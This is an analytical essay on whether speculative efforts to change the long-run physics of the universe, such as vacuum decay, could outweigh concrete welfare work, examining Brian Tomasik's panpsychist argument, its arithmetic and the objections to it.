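# Changing the long-run physics of the universe compared with improving the welfare of minds

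## What is being compared?

The choice between changing the long-run physics of the universe and improving the welfare of minds is a problem in ethics that also draws on philosophy of mind and cosmology. In its simplest form, a donor or researcher who wants to do good must decide how to use limited money and time. She can help minds that exist now or soon will, whether people, animals or perhaps one day minds that run on computers. Or she can work towards a distant future in which a far more capable civilisation permanently changes how physics works, in the hope that things then go better for whatever the universe still contains.

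The first kind of work, concrete welfare work, aims to help an identifiable kind of mind and has effects that someone can observe. For example, a campaign might persuade slaughterhouses to stun pigs reliably before killing them. Fewer pigs would then be conscious at slaughter, and an inspector could check this.

The second kind could happen through vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision could in principle tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and leave different constants of nature behind. It would also destroy everyone in its path, and nobody could inspect the result.

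Brian Tomasik, an American researcher, compares these two kinds of work in *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, an essay on his website Essays on Reducing Suffering. He has experience with the more concrete work of improving welfare. The entry *Brian Tomasik* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits him with doing perhaps more than any other individual to establish wild animal welfare as a field. His website's index lists the Humane Slaughter Association among the organisations he thinks do important work.

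The essay has no single date. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, give 2014, while Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, give 2020. Both years may be defensible, since Tomasik revises his essays for years after publishing them and prefers to cite them by title, without a year. This one contains an update from 2015 and discusses a post from 2018. His views also changed. He first came across the idea in 2006, in a paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and doubted then that anyone could act on it. During 2014 he came to accept a form of panpsychism, the view that all matter has some trace of mind or experience. Tomasik (2014) briefly argues in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* that consciousness is intrinsic to computation and every physical process is a computation, so every physical process has some kind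 of consciousness, however alien.

Tomasik calls the physics essay sincere but exploratory, and says he is no expert on its topics. He expects some readers to take it for a joke. His preface cites Poe's law, the observation that without a blatant sign of humour someone will mistake any parody of extremism for the real thing. It also gives a variant he has heard about consequentialism, the theory that only consequences make acts right or wrong: "Any sufficiently advanced consequentialism is indistinguishable from its own parody." His worry was reasonable, since the essay itself quotes a 2018 April Fools' Day post in which Arvan imagined the slow death of the universe as a nearly endless ordeal for matter. Tomasik records only one reaction, "Somebody think of the electrons!", from the futurist Anders Sandberg.

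Tomasik argues that if the simplest physical events matter morally at all, then speculative ways of changing the long-run future of physics may outweigh any concrete work, however successful, for the welfare of "intelligent computations". These include pigs, people and any digital minds that our descendants might build. But he limits the claim to the part of a person's moral concern that extends to physics. He thinks of his own values as a parliament with several parties, in which the party that cares about physics holds only some of the seats.

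### Welfare, moral weight and expected value

Welfare is how well or badly things go for a being from its own point of view. Gottlieb and Fischer point to the enormous difference between burning an old newspaper and burning an old friend. The difference exists largely because the friend has welfare. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences, while objective list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Tomasik writes mainly about suffering, but the comparison also applies to positive welfare.

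Moral weight is how much one unit of a thing's welfare counts compared with a human's. Suppose, to take an example from Gottlieb and Fischer, that 5 humans and 2,500 pigs are each about to go through ten minutes of comparable pain. The pain costs each of them 5 units of welfare, and a rescuer can spare only one group. If a unit of pig welfare has a moral weight of 0.001, the sums are:

- Humans: 5 units × 1 × 5 individuals = 25
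- Pigs: 5 units × 0.001 × 2,500 individuals = 12.5

So the rescuer should help the humans. Gottlieb and Fischer do not defend these particular numbers, and changing them easily reverses the verdict. With 5,000 pigs the two options tie, and with 5,001 the rescuer should help the pigs. A low moral weight never settles a comparison by itself, because enough beings can make up for it. The argument for physics relies on the same multiplication, with far larger numbers.

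Some philosophers would discount the amount of welfare instead of its moral weight. On what Gottlieb and Fischer call the unitarian view, a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it, but a pig may be able to have less of it. If the same ten minutes reduce each pig's welfare by 0.005 units instead of 5, the total again comes to 12.5. The choice between the two methods makes no practical difference for pigs, but it distinguishes two reasons an electron might count for nothing. The electron might have no welfare, in which case the result is zero however generous its moral weight, or it might have some welfare that we should give a weight of zero. Tomasik, who writes loosely of the "importance" of a proton relative to a human, has to rule out both.

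There is disagreement about whether anything scores exactly zero. In notes from a 2016 conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, its researcher Luke Muehlhauser held that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, before it has any consciousness or moral weight. Tomasik held that everything fits the concept of consciousness to some non-zero degree. A reader who is certain that Muehlhauser is right can stop here, but that certainty is hard to justify, and a less certain reader has to consider probabilities.

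Expected value is the standard way to handle those. It is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

A donor might have to choose between sparing 100 hens a bad death for certain and funding a long shot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of sparing a million. The long shot has the higher expected value, 1,000 hens rather than 100, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. But if it also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of condemning a million hens who would otherwise have been fine, its expected value would be zero. A larger payoff can make up for a low chance of success, but not for ignorance about whether the result will be good or bad.

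### Who would change physics, and when

No donor will alter the vacuum herself, so the physics side of the comparison depends on a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science. Tomasik uses the word without defining it and refers both to "a superintelligence" and to a superintelligent civilisation. Either will do here, as long as it could understand physics far better than we do and act on a very large scale. The donor might try to make it more likely that such an agent exists, that it cares about the right things, or that it studies the question. Any of these steps can fail, and the slaughterhouse campaign doesn't depend on anything like them.

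The comparison also requires a sense of how much time there is. Stars should keep forming and shining for roughly 10 to 100 trillion years, and the universe is less than 14 billion years old. After the stars burn out, mostly dead stars, black holes and brown dwarfs (objects too light to have become stars) will remain. On rare occasions, two brown dwarfs will collide and form a small red star. Ordinary matter may eventually decay. Black holes also lose mass, by giving off radiation extremely slowly, and the largest will take roughly 10^100 years (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) to evaporate.

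After that, the universe is expected to become near-empty space that expands at an accelerating rate forever, which physicists call de Sitter space. This assumes that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, stays constant. Even then, space keeps its vacuum energy, the energy it has when no particles are present, which Tomasik puts at about a billionth of a joule per cubic metre.

These stages differ so much in length that a diagram drawn to scale would be useless. If the first 10^100 years were a line across the observable universe, the age of stars would take up far less than the width of an atom. Minds need usable energy, so they would exist near the beginning. Tomasik expects computation to become impossible well before the era of black holes, but to be generous he allows it until 10^200 years from now, the longest estimate he found for the decay of all protons and neutrons. That period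 is still finite, whereas the empty stage after it has no end on the standard picture.

### How this differs from concern for future people

Many people already believe that the far future should guide what we do today. The usual argument, called longtermism, is about people. If civilisation survives, future people could outnumber those alive now by trillions to one, and if they count as much as we do, even a small improvement in their prospects is worth a great deal. The argument concerns minds that live in the next billions of years, while there are still stars to power them. Longtermists therefore advise keeping civilisation alive and making sure it treats its members well.

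In the physics argument, the value lies in events below the level of minds, such as two electrons repelling each other, and above all in what happens in empty space after the last mind has gone. Civilisation matters as a means of changing those events. Tomasik says that, on this view, the main value of intelligence (or its main disvalue, since it might make things worse) would be in exploring physics and finding a way to transform its long-term character. He pictures a civilisation that lets those who want happy digital lives run them almost to the end, and only then, when there is little left to lose, tries to change the vacuum for the sake of everything that comes after.

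A person can accept either argument without the other. Someone who gives every future person equal weight, but is sure that only brains have welfare, has no reason to care about empty space. The two arguments can also lead to opposite conclusions. Tomasik notes that if most of the universe is dead matter, a person who wants less suffering should worry about a civilisation that fills it with computers, because some of the new minds may suffer. If the matter is already suffering, she might welcome a civilisation clever enough to relieve it, or dread one that liked matter and decided to make more. Tomasik lists digital minds and fundamental physics separately when he divides up his own effort, which seems right.

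The two concerns overlap in one case. Given endless time, random fluctuations in empty space might assemble a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms briefly by chance rather than through evolution or design. *The Big Slurp could eat the Boltzmann brains*, a half-serious post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its case for physics on these minds alone. It argues that humanity should survive long enough for its physicists to learn how to stop such minds from forming and suffering forever. This argument requires that empty space keep fluctuating and that there be a way to intervene, but it doesn't require any claim about the feelings of electrons.

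### The premises, as questions

The case for putting physics first depends on a chain of premises, and a reader can get off at any of them.

1. Does the arithmetic work? That is, can a minute moral weight, multiplied by enough events over enough time, exceed everything that minds will ever experience?
2. Could the simplest physical events have any welfare?
3. Does empty space stay active forever, or does it settle into a state in which nothing happens that could matter?
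4. Which lasting changes to physics are conceivable, and does anything we know rule them out?
5. If a superintelligence could make such a change, would chance have made it later anyway?
6. Would a superintelligence with moral values choose differently from one whose goals were an accident, and would its choice be better?
7. What does concrete work for minds achieve, and so what would a donor give up by turning to physics?
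8. Should a tiny probability of an enormous stake decide the matter?
9. Does anyone know which changes would make things better and which worse, and if nobody does, how should people divide their effort?

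## How does the argument for putting physics first work?

Tomasik never lists his premises in order. Pieced together from his essay on Reducing Suffering, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Outcomes are better or worse partly because of the welfare in them, and amounts of welfare add up across beings, events and times. (Moral)
2. The simplest physical events have some welfare, or at least might. (Factual)
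3. Any welfare they have carries a moral weight above zero. (Moral)
4. There are so many of these events, over so long a time, that their number makes up for a minute moral weight. (Factual)
5. Therefore almost all the welfare that matters, in expectation, lies in physics and not in minds.
6. Some future agent could permanently change how these events go. (Factual)
7. What people do now could affect whether that happens, and whether it is an improvement. (Factual)
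8. People should put their effort where its expected value is highest. (Moral)
9. Therefore ways of changing the long-run future of physics may outweigh all concrete work for minds.

The line between fact and morality is least clear when it comes to consciousness. Roelofs and Kuske separate three questions for panpsychists: which things are conscious, what sort of consciousness each has, and what sort matters for moral status. Only the last is a moral question, and Muehlhauser's objection to Tomasik is partly moral. According to the Open Philanthropy notes, he wouldn't become fond of sea slugs merely because some model puts them a finite distance from something he is fond of. For the same reason, he doesn't extend his concern for conscious beings to electrons.

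Tomasik partly agrees with him. He regards panpsychism as an attitude people adopt towards physical processes rather than a fact they might discover, which would make premise 2 another moral premise. He offers a separate argument to readers who think consciousness is a matter of fact. They need only accept that electrons might be conscious, and then multiply the value at stake by that probability.

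The adding up in premise 1 is also controversial. Someone who thinks that no number of pinpricks could be as bad as one torture can reject the premise. Even Tomasik thinks that adding up is ultimately a mistake, because the universe is one whole and not a collection of separate parts, but he keeps doing it because he has no better alternative.

### Atoms against people

The present-day version of the sum needs only two counts. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and Earth has about 10^10 people. Let w be the importance of one atom's welfare, with a person's set at 1. Atoms then matter more in total when

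w × 10^80 > 10^10, or w > 10^-70

The same method gives a threshold of 10^-9 for the world's 10^19 insects and 10^-20 for its 10^30 bacteria.

A threshold of 10^-70 is extremely low. A human body has about 7 × 10^27 atoms. If each had exactly this importance, together they would add less than 10^-42 of a person's importance, too little for anyone to notice. But that doesn't show that an atom reaches the threshold. People have no intuitions about numbers this small, and Tomasik allows that the true figure could be far lower.

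The counts are rough, too. They compare the atoms in the whole universe with the people on one planet. If 10^20 other planets each had ten billion people, the threshold would rise to 10^-50. A person in agony should also count for orders of magnitude more than a person with an itch. In the other direction, atoms interact far faster than people have thoughts, which may make them more important per second. The count of atoms also leaves out dark matter and dark energy, which make up about 95 per cent of the universe's mass and energy.

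Most of the atoms may not exist. The Reducing Suffering essay treats it as reasonably likely that we live in a virtual reality whose makers save computing power by simulating minds in detail and physics only where someone looks. The figure of 10^80 would then be far too high. Tomasik adds that work to help far-future minds would also lose much of its importance, so it isn't clear which side this helps.

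### Years of minds against years of vacuum

Now suppose that an atom counts for much less than 10^-70 of a person, so that people outweigh atoms today. Tomasik thinks physics still wins in the end because it lasts longer. He compares two lengths of time:

- Intelligent computation: at most 10^200 years
- Vacuum energy: 10^(10^(10^56)) years

The larger number is easiest to read from the top exponent down. 10^56 is a 1 followed by 56 zeros. 10^(10^56) is a 1 followed by 10^56 zeros. 10^(10^(10^56)) is a 1 followed by 10^(10^56) zeros, too many to write out even with one zero on every atom in the observable universe.

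To divide one power of ten by another, we subtract the exponents:

10^(10^(10^56)) ÷ 10^200 = 10^(10^(10^56) − 200)

Dividing by 10^200 subtracts 200 from the exponent, which was a 1 followed by 10^56 zeros and becomes a long row of nines ending in 800. Subtracting 200 from a million changes it by one part in 5,000, but here the change is about one part in 10^(10^56). Changing units has a similarly negligible effect. Measuring the vacuum's lifetime in nanoseconds instead of years would add 16 or 17 to the exponent.

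This lowers the threshold from 10^-70 so far that moral weight hardly matters. Physics comes first unless we give vacuum energy what Tomasik calls "basically exactly zero weight".

He then considers someone who thinks that consciousness is all or nothing. This person gives a probability of only 10^(−10^(10^55)) to the idea that a pair of virtual particles, which in the usual description appear in empty space and quickly vanish, is conscious. Multiplying by that probability gives

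10^(10^(10^56)) × 10^(−10^(10^55)) = 10^(10^(10^56) − 10^(10^55))

Because 55 and 56 are at the top of a tower of exponents, 10^(10^56) is larger than 10^(10^55) by a factor of 10^(9 × 10^55), so the subtraction again leaves the exponent practically unchanged. To cancel the ratio, the sceptic would need a probability of about 1 in 10^(10^56). Nobody has a considered opinion about probabilities this small, and it is controversial whether they should influence anyone's decisions.

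### The finish line

Tomasik stops counting at 10^(10^(10^56)) years, the estimated time when a random fluctuation starts a new big bang. The parent universe carries on after that, and on the standard picture empty space lasts forever. But without a cutoff he would be comparing a finite time with an infinite one, and any weight above zero would make physics infinitely more important. He wants the ratio to be as conservative as possible. The new big bang is a sensible cutoff because it might also bring new minds.

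The estimate is far from settled. In Preposterous Universe's *The Arrow of Time*, the physicist Sean Carroll says of whether the scenario of new big bangs from empty space is correct, "We're not sure yet." The estimate also reaches much further than most work on the far future. *A Dying Universe*, a survey of what will happen to stars, galaxies and black holes, measures time by the exponent when years are written as a power of 10. The universe is now at about 10 on this scale, the survey goes up to 100, and Tomasik's estimate reaches 10^(10^56). Even over its shorter range, the survey assumes as an "article of faith" that the laws of physics stay constant.

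In a footnote, Tomasik extends the calculation past its original endpoint. The first universe has one big bang and one long empty period. It then produces a second universe, and both go through a long period, which makes 2 big bangs and 3 long periods. As each universe keeps producing another, the totals become 4 and 7, then 8 and 15, then 16 and 31. The ratio of big bangs to long periods approaches one half, so each big bang comes with two long periods instead of one, which makes no difference because the number being doubled is already so large.

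However, he rightly worries that the answer depends on how one takes the limit. *Eternal inflation and its implications* illustrates the problem with whole numbers. If we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are odd. But if we write two odd numbers and then one even number (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on), the share of odd numbers approaches two thirds, although the list still includes every number. With infinitely many universes, whether "most of their years are empty" similarly depends on the order in which we count the years.

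Counting in a different order could reverse Tomasik's result. In many models of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, the expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new universes. *Inflation* gives a time constant of about 10^-37 seconds for this growth, so the inflating volume nearly triples in that time. One could count everything that has happened in all universes up to some moment, then move that moment later and later. At every stage, newborn universes would outnumber those a second older by a factor with more than 10^36 digits. Very few of the universes counted would be old enough to contain people, and far fewer would be old enough to be empty. Minds would then outweigh the long empty stage, although the hot matter of newborn universes would outweigh both.

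Other ways of counting are possible, but there is no agreement on a better one. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) describes the problem as open and notes that many reasonable-looking orders of counting lead to plainly false predictions. Olum (2012) is more pessimistic. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* proposes two minimal axioms for any sensible method and proves that no method satisfies both in a simple toy model. In some more realistic cases a method can satisfy both, but he finds all such methods unacceptable for other reasons. Tomasik's sum avoids the difficulty only because he chose to stop it at the first new big bang.

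### Years, volume and events

The sum compares years, and a year is not an amount of welfare. It treats a year with ten billion people in it the same as a year with 10^100. To compare welfare, we need three quantities for each side:

years × events per year × importance of each event

Having more minds barely helps civilisation in this comparison. If civilisation had 10^100 minds at every moment, the exponent in the ratio would fall by only another 100.

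Counting volume strengthens the case for putting physics first. In de Sitter space distances double about every 12 billion years, so the volume of the vacuum grows eightfold in that time, while minds get no new matter to run on. Counting volume also shortens the wait for a new big bang. One patch of fixed size takes roughly 10^(10^(10^56)) years to produce one, but an expanding region soon contains an enormous number of such patches, and any of them could be first. The wait then falls to roughly 10^(10^56) years, which has one fewer level of exponents but is still vastly longer than 10^200 years. Multiplying patches by years up to that point gives about 10^(10^(10^56)) again, because an event this improbable needs about that many chances.

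Events are harder to count, because it isn't clear what one event is. Tomasik cites Carroll's view that particles are really excitations of fields, like waves in an ocean, and a field doesn't come in obvious units. But even under a very strict definition, events would far outnumber the minds any civilisation could create. Suppose that only complete, human-like minds matter, and that empty space produces one as a Boltzmann brain every 10^(10^50) years, which is Tomasik's figure for when the first one would appear. There would still be 10^(10^(10^56) − 10^50) of them over the 10^(10^(10^56)) years being considered.

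The ratio holds only if the rate is above zero. Some physicists believe that empty space eventually settles into a state where nothing happens. If so, the years it spends in that state count for nothing, and the case for putting physics first would have to rest on the matter and energy that exist before then. Tomasik thinks the case could still succeed, but admits that it is "less of a slam dunk".

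### From where the value lies to what anyone can change

Even if all of this works, it only gets us to premise 5, that almost all the welfare at stake lies in physics. That isn't yet a reason to work on physics. Far more animals suffered in the past than will suffer this year, but no charity tries to help the animals of the Cretaceous. What matters to a donor is the difference she can make:

value of her work = change in the probability of a better outcome × how much better it is

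If she can't change the probability, the size of the stake is irrelevant. Tomasik mentions one possible case, in which the sentience in basic physics depends directly on energy. Because energy is conserved, nobody could change how much of this sentience exists. Even if physics contained nearly all the welfare in the universe, nobody could do anything about it unless they could improve its quality.

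Tomasik briefly replies that the claim that we can't affect most of physics "seems wrong given the possibility of weird things like vacuum decay". *The Big Slurp could eat the Boltzmann brains* also suggests triggering vacuum decay on purpose to keep Boltzmann brains from forming, and cites a ChatGPT response saying it would work. Neither source shows that anyone could trigger vacuum decay.

The change would also have to be permanent. Suppose a civilisation improves physics for 10^300 years, and then everything goes back to how it was. The improvement lasts 10^100 times longer than Tomasik allows for minds, but it outweighs everything minds do only if a year of it is worth more than 10^-100 of a year of civilisation. We would then be arguing about tiny moral weights again, as we were with atoms. Tomasik can ignore how small those weights are only if the change lasts about as long as the vacuum.

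Finally, somebody alive today has to be able to influence the result. A donor's money helps only if civilisation survives, becomes capable enough, cares about physics, finds a way to change it, chooses an improvement, and achieves something that chance wouldn't have achieved anyway. If each of these six steps had a one-in-a-thousand chance, given the ones before it, all six would have a chance of 10^-18. On Tomasik's arithmetic, that is no obstacle, because the ratio is large enough for the argument to hold even after dividing it by 10^200. But a large ratio can't make up for a donor having no influence at all.

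Tomasik draws a much weaker conclusion than his arithmetic alone would support. In the Reducing Suffering essay, he says only that speculative ways of changing long-run physics "may dominate" concrete work, and only for the physics seats in his moral parliament. The seats reflect how much a person cares about each view, not how much is at stake under it, so even a ratio of 10^(10^(10^56)) doesn't give physics an extra seat. His suggested division gives the most speculative causes, including physics, a quarter of his resources, and that quarter includes the time he spent writing the essay.

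## Could the simplest physical events have any welfare?

If the simplest physical events have zero welfare, multiplying that by Tomasik's enormous ratio still gives zero. He thinks they might have some welfare mainly because he can't find a point at which a process becomes too simple to have any.

Tomasik compares two events. In one, someone touches a hot stove and a reflex pulls the hand away. In the other, two protons come close together and move apart because both are positively charged. Both events fit the abstract description "when a certain condition holds, withdraw." The reflex involves vastly more machinery, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

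Many people would reply that they don't care about unconscious reflexes either. So Tomasik adds the effects that a burn can have on the rest of the brain, which make the event more conscious. Similarly, he adds that the protons' repulsion could disturb many neighbouring particles and leave lasting traces, from which a physicist could later work out what had happened.

The comparison between simple physical events and a hand pulling back from a burn depends on leaving out details. The description "when a certain condition holds, withdraw" also fits a stockbroker's standing order to sell a share when its price falls too far. A reflex can pull the hand back before anything hurts, so what makes a burn bad seems to lie in the details that the description leaves out.

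The lack of a clear line is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain still isn't a heap. In *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the philosopher Philip Goff says that as organisms become simpler, consciousness might suddenly switch off, or it might fade without ever quite reaching zero. Panpsychists think it fades but persists all the way down to electrons and quarks, and they need some further reason to prefer that answer.

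### What panpsychists claim

The usual argument that the simplest physical things have experiences starts from the fact that physics describes what mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves. According to what Gottlieb and Fischer call Russellian panpsychism, arguably the most popular version of panpsychism, some of the properties that play the roles of mass and charge are very simple experiences, and human experience consists of them. A post published by Oxford University Press (2017) describes a related argument, championed by the philosopher Galen Strawson, that we can make sense of consciousness emerging in brains only if it was already present in electrons and quarks.

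*Electrons don't think* (2019), a physicist's blog post, complains that panpsychists ignore their view's conflict with the evidence. This objection seems hasty against the Russellian version, which doesn't predict that an electron will behave any differently. It's hard to see which experiment could conflict with that version, but this also means that no experiment can support it.

Most panpsychists claim only that particles have some extremely rudimentary experience, not that they think. The basic view leaves open whether this experience is pleasant, unpleasant or neither. Panprotopsychists hold a related but weaker view, that particles have special properties that aren't experiences but add up to experience when enough particles come together in the right structure.

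Tomasik's own version starts from a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that every ordinary open physical system realises every abstract finite automaton, a simple model of a computer. Putnam meant this to refute functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right processes. Tomasik instead accepts functionalism and concludes that simple systems have some degree of mental life. But if running the right automaton is enough for a mind, Putnam's result implies that a rock has far more than a trace of one, because it would realise the automata for both a person in agony and a person in bliss. To avoid this, a functionalist has to say which realisations count, and then it is no longer obvious that those in a rock do.

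### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) assigns each system a value, Φ (phi), which measures how much information belongs to the whole system rather than to its separate parts. According to the theory, a system with a higher Φ is more conscious. Tomasik notes that even a hydrogen ion has a Φ above zero.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, objected that the theory implies the wrong systems are conscious. His examples are networks of XOR gates, components that output 1 when their two inputs differ. If the gates have the right connections, the network can have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. As Pautz (2018) puts it, simple physical systems may have arbitrarily high levels of integrated information.

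In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi accepted the conclusion and replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. A grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, so a million gates would score about 1,000. Φ has no upper limit as the grid grows, so a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain.

Intuition can count against a mathematical theory of consciousness because any test of the theory has to start from cases we already feel sure about. No instrument detects consciousness, as Aaronson (2019) acknowledges in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*. Tononi seems to rely on such cases himself when intuition favors his theory. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson points out that Tononi cited the low Φ of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that seems unconscious, as a success for the theory. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information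 Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, offers evidence that Φ fails even as a measure of integrated information.

Tomasik agrees that Aaronson found a flaw. He suggests that a better theory might still find vast amounts of sentience in physics, but nobody has such a theory yet. IIT also supports his view less than its non-zero values suggest, because under its exclusion rule, when a larger system is more integrated than its parts, only the larger system is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of people who communicate so intensely that the group becomes conscious and its members stop being conscious. Roelofs and Kuske apply the rule to a water molecule, which would be conscious in the air but not after becoming part of someone's brain. So even if IIT is true, consciousness isn't present in every particle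 all the time. Φ also doesn't measure whether an experience is good or bad.

### From experience to pleasure and pain

If particles have experiences, they might have welfare even if those experiences feel neither good nor bad. Gottlieb and Fischer imagine Grey, whose only experience is of a uniform grey field and is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If only pleasure and pain affect welfare, nothing can go well or badly for Grey. But if knowledge is also good for those who have it, and some experiences are themselves a form of knowledge, perhaps Grey has a little welfare, and electrons might too.

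*What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?* (Zakeri, 2024) doubts that the simplest physical events have any welfare. The knowledge that people usually count as good for us is knowledge of facts, such as knowing that a book is on the table. Panpsychists don't need to attribute beliefs of that kind to electrons to explain human consciousness, so they have no reason to suppose that electrons have them. Zakeri also thinks that bare experience isn't a welfare good. This seems right, and it means that the case for welfare in physics needs pleasure and pain, or something close to them.

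Gottlieb and Fischer offer an argument that the simplest physical events could have welfare. Suppose Jane falls downstairs and breaks a bone. Russellian panpsychists want her agony to follow, with no gaps, from the experiences of her particles and the way those particles are arranged. It is hard to see how agony could follow from experiences that feel neither good nor bad, however the particles are arranged. So some of the particles' experiences must already feel good or bad. Zakeri accepts this argument.

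Roelofs and Kuske don't find it decisive. Pain might come from a particular arrangement of elements that are only somewhat like pain. They mention Freud's idea that the mind must "bind" raw excitations before the drive towards pleasure can act on them. A panpsychist can say that pain arises from such an arrangement and still claim that experience itself is irreducible.

Tomasik argues from experience to suffering in a different way. He thinks "suffering" and "happiness" are graded concepts, just as "consciousness" is. If there is no cutoff below which a system has no consciousness, there should be no cutoff for suffering either. He readily accepts that his view implies "pansufferingism" and "panbeautyism" as well as panpsychism, so that everything suffers slightly and is slightly beautiful.

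However, something that comes in degrees can still be completely absent. Water can be any depth, and a puddle's edge may be hard to find, but a dry road has no water on it. Tomasik needs a reason beyond the lack of a sharp boundary to think that suffering never reaches zero. His argument also applies equally to happiness, so it gives no more reason to think an electron suffers than to think it is happy.

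### What pain does in animals

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, grants that nobody can rule out suffering in bacteria or simple physical events, but thinks we have strong reasons to doubt it. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to remove pain, suffering or both, yet their brains still contain countless particles, electrical signals and cells. The same is true of anyone who feels fine at the moment. So none of these can be enough to produce suffering.

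Tomasik could reply that an electron's suffering is its own, so a person who feels fine can no more detect it than a stranger's headache. Vinding considers the possibility of suffering in a brain that the person can't access, and answers that the processes a person does experience also involve particles. But this doesn't settle the matter if each particle has its own experience, and the amounts of suffering might be too small to notice. Vinding's examples are stronger evidence against *significant* suffering in simple things than against the trace of suffering that the case for changing physics requires.

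Painless experiences cause more trouble for Gottlieb and Fischer's argument about Jane. If human experience consists of particle experiences, and some of those are painful, it is unclear why a person who feels fine feels no pain at all. Perhaps the way the particle experiences are arranged cancels the pain. But if an arrangement can turn painful particle experiences into a painless human one, it might also turn painless particle experiences into agony. In that case, the pain of Jane's broken bone wouldn't show that her particles can suffer.

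Vinding also argues from biology that research links suffering in animals to specific genes and neural structures. If suffering were a general feature of matter, we would expect to find it linked to a much wider range of things. He compares suffering with wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share the event with one's Instagram followers. Nobody is agnostic about whether electrons want this, because we know how much brain and culture the desire requires. We may fail to notice how much machinery suffering requires too. Vinding admits that this desire is far more specific than suffering in general, so the comparison should lower our confidence in electron suffering, but only somewhat.

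The role of pain in animals supports the same conclusion. Roelofs and Kuske note that pain comes from the brain activity that usually follows tissue damage, not from the damage itself. An anaesthetic that blocks this activity stops the pain. An animal also has to weigh several drives against each other. If a hungry rat crosses an electrified floor only when there is enough food to gain, its choice gives us some evidence about how bad the shock is for it, and we have no such evidence for an electron.

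Tomasik suggests that electrons "very crudely" engage in nociception, the detection and avoidance of harmful stimuli, when they move away from other electrons. Roelofs and Kuske reply that nothing in this behaviour favours pain over pleasure. The electron might move to lessen the pain of being close or to increase the pleasure of being far away. Someone already convinced that particles feel something good or bad could conclude that we can't tell which. For anyone else, the symmetry is some reason to think that particles feel neither, because their behaviour is too simple to fit either pattern.

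### Would electrons matter morally?

Even a panpsychist can deny that electrons matter. Tomasik reports that Howe (2015) reaches this conclusion in *If Matter Matters*, a master's thesis that defends panpsychism as more plausible than its critics allow. Roelofs and Kuske quote the philosopher Keith Frankish, who argues that a property found everywhere can't have ethical significance in itself. They expect few panpsychists to accept this, since the case for panpsychism relies on consciousness being deep and important.

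Zakeri points out that the answer also depends on the moral theory. If moral status belongs only to agents who can act for reasons, as some followers of Kant believe, then electrons lack it even if they have experience. If it belongs to whatever has welfare, electrons could have it. Zakeri would still rank them well below humans, because their experience need only be rich enough to explain ours.

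Gottlieb and Fischer take seriously the view that electrons have experiences continuously, just as they always have mass, and electrons last as long as the universe does. They conclude that if an electron can have welfare, and we don't discount that welfare, its lifetime capacity for welfare may be greater than that of a human or any other known being. A single electron could then matter a great deal, even before we consider how many there are.

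However, these authors mostly agree about the practical implications. Gottlieb and Fischer and Zakeri all accept that particles have moral standing if panpsychism is true, but deny that this clearly gives us a reason to treat particles differently. Roelofs and Kuske expect panpsychism to affect how we think about insects, and perhaps plants, more than how we think about electrons.

### What would have the welfare?

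Electrons, the example so far, may be the wrong candidates for having welfare. If an electron is a wave in a field, it's unclear whether any welfare would belong to the wave, a region of the field, or the whole field. Gottlieb and Fischer note that Russellian panpsychism doesn't specify which things are fundamental. On some versions, the fundamental thing is the universe as a whole.

The choice makes an absurdly large difference to the count. Roelofs and Kuske describe universalists, who believe that every object and every collection of objects is conscious. (Roelofs would leave out collections whose parts don't interact at all, but gravity connects nearly everything.) Three atoms already make seven collections: each atom alone, the three pairs, and all three together. For the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, the number of conscious subjects would be:

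- One for the whole universe: 1
- One for each atom: 10^80
- One for each collection of atoms: about 10^(3 × 10^79)

If each of the universe's 10^80 atoms is a subject, together they would outweigh everyone alive today even if each mattered only 10^-70 as much as a person. If the universe is instead a single subject, it would have to matter more than ten billion people. Zakeri argues that it could, since its consciousness would include everyone else's. But then we would be counting the same pains twice, once as ours and once as the universe's.

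Tomasik suspects that the smallest or the largest scale will dominate, because functions often reach their maximum at one end of a range. This argument is weak because even if the smallest scale has the most subjects, the welfare of each might fall to zero well before that scale. He also proposes adding up welfare across all levels, so that we value three systems separately and then also value the larger system they form. This avoids having to choose one level, but it counts the same welfare more than once. IIT's exclusion rule would prevent the double counting, but only by denying that most of the candidate systems are subjects.

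We can calculate a field's welfare by multiplying an amount per cubic metre by its volume only if welfare adds up as mass does. Two one-kilogram bags of flour weigh two kilograms together, but two cups of tea at 60 degrees poured into a pot are still at 60 degrees. If a field has a single experience that is no more intense when the field is larger, then a larger field has no more welfare. Nobody has shown whether welfare behaves like mass or like temperature.

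The argument from time would lose less force, because one subject that lasts as long as the vacuum could still outweigh a civilisation that lasts 10^200 years, if the subject has any welfare during those years.

### Good or bad on balance?

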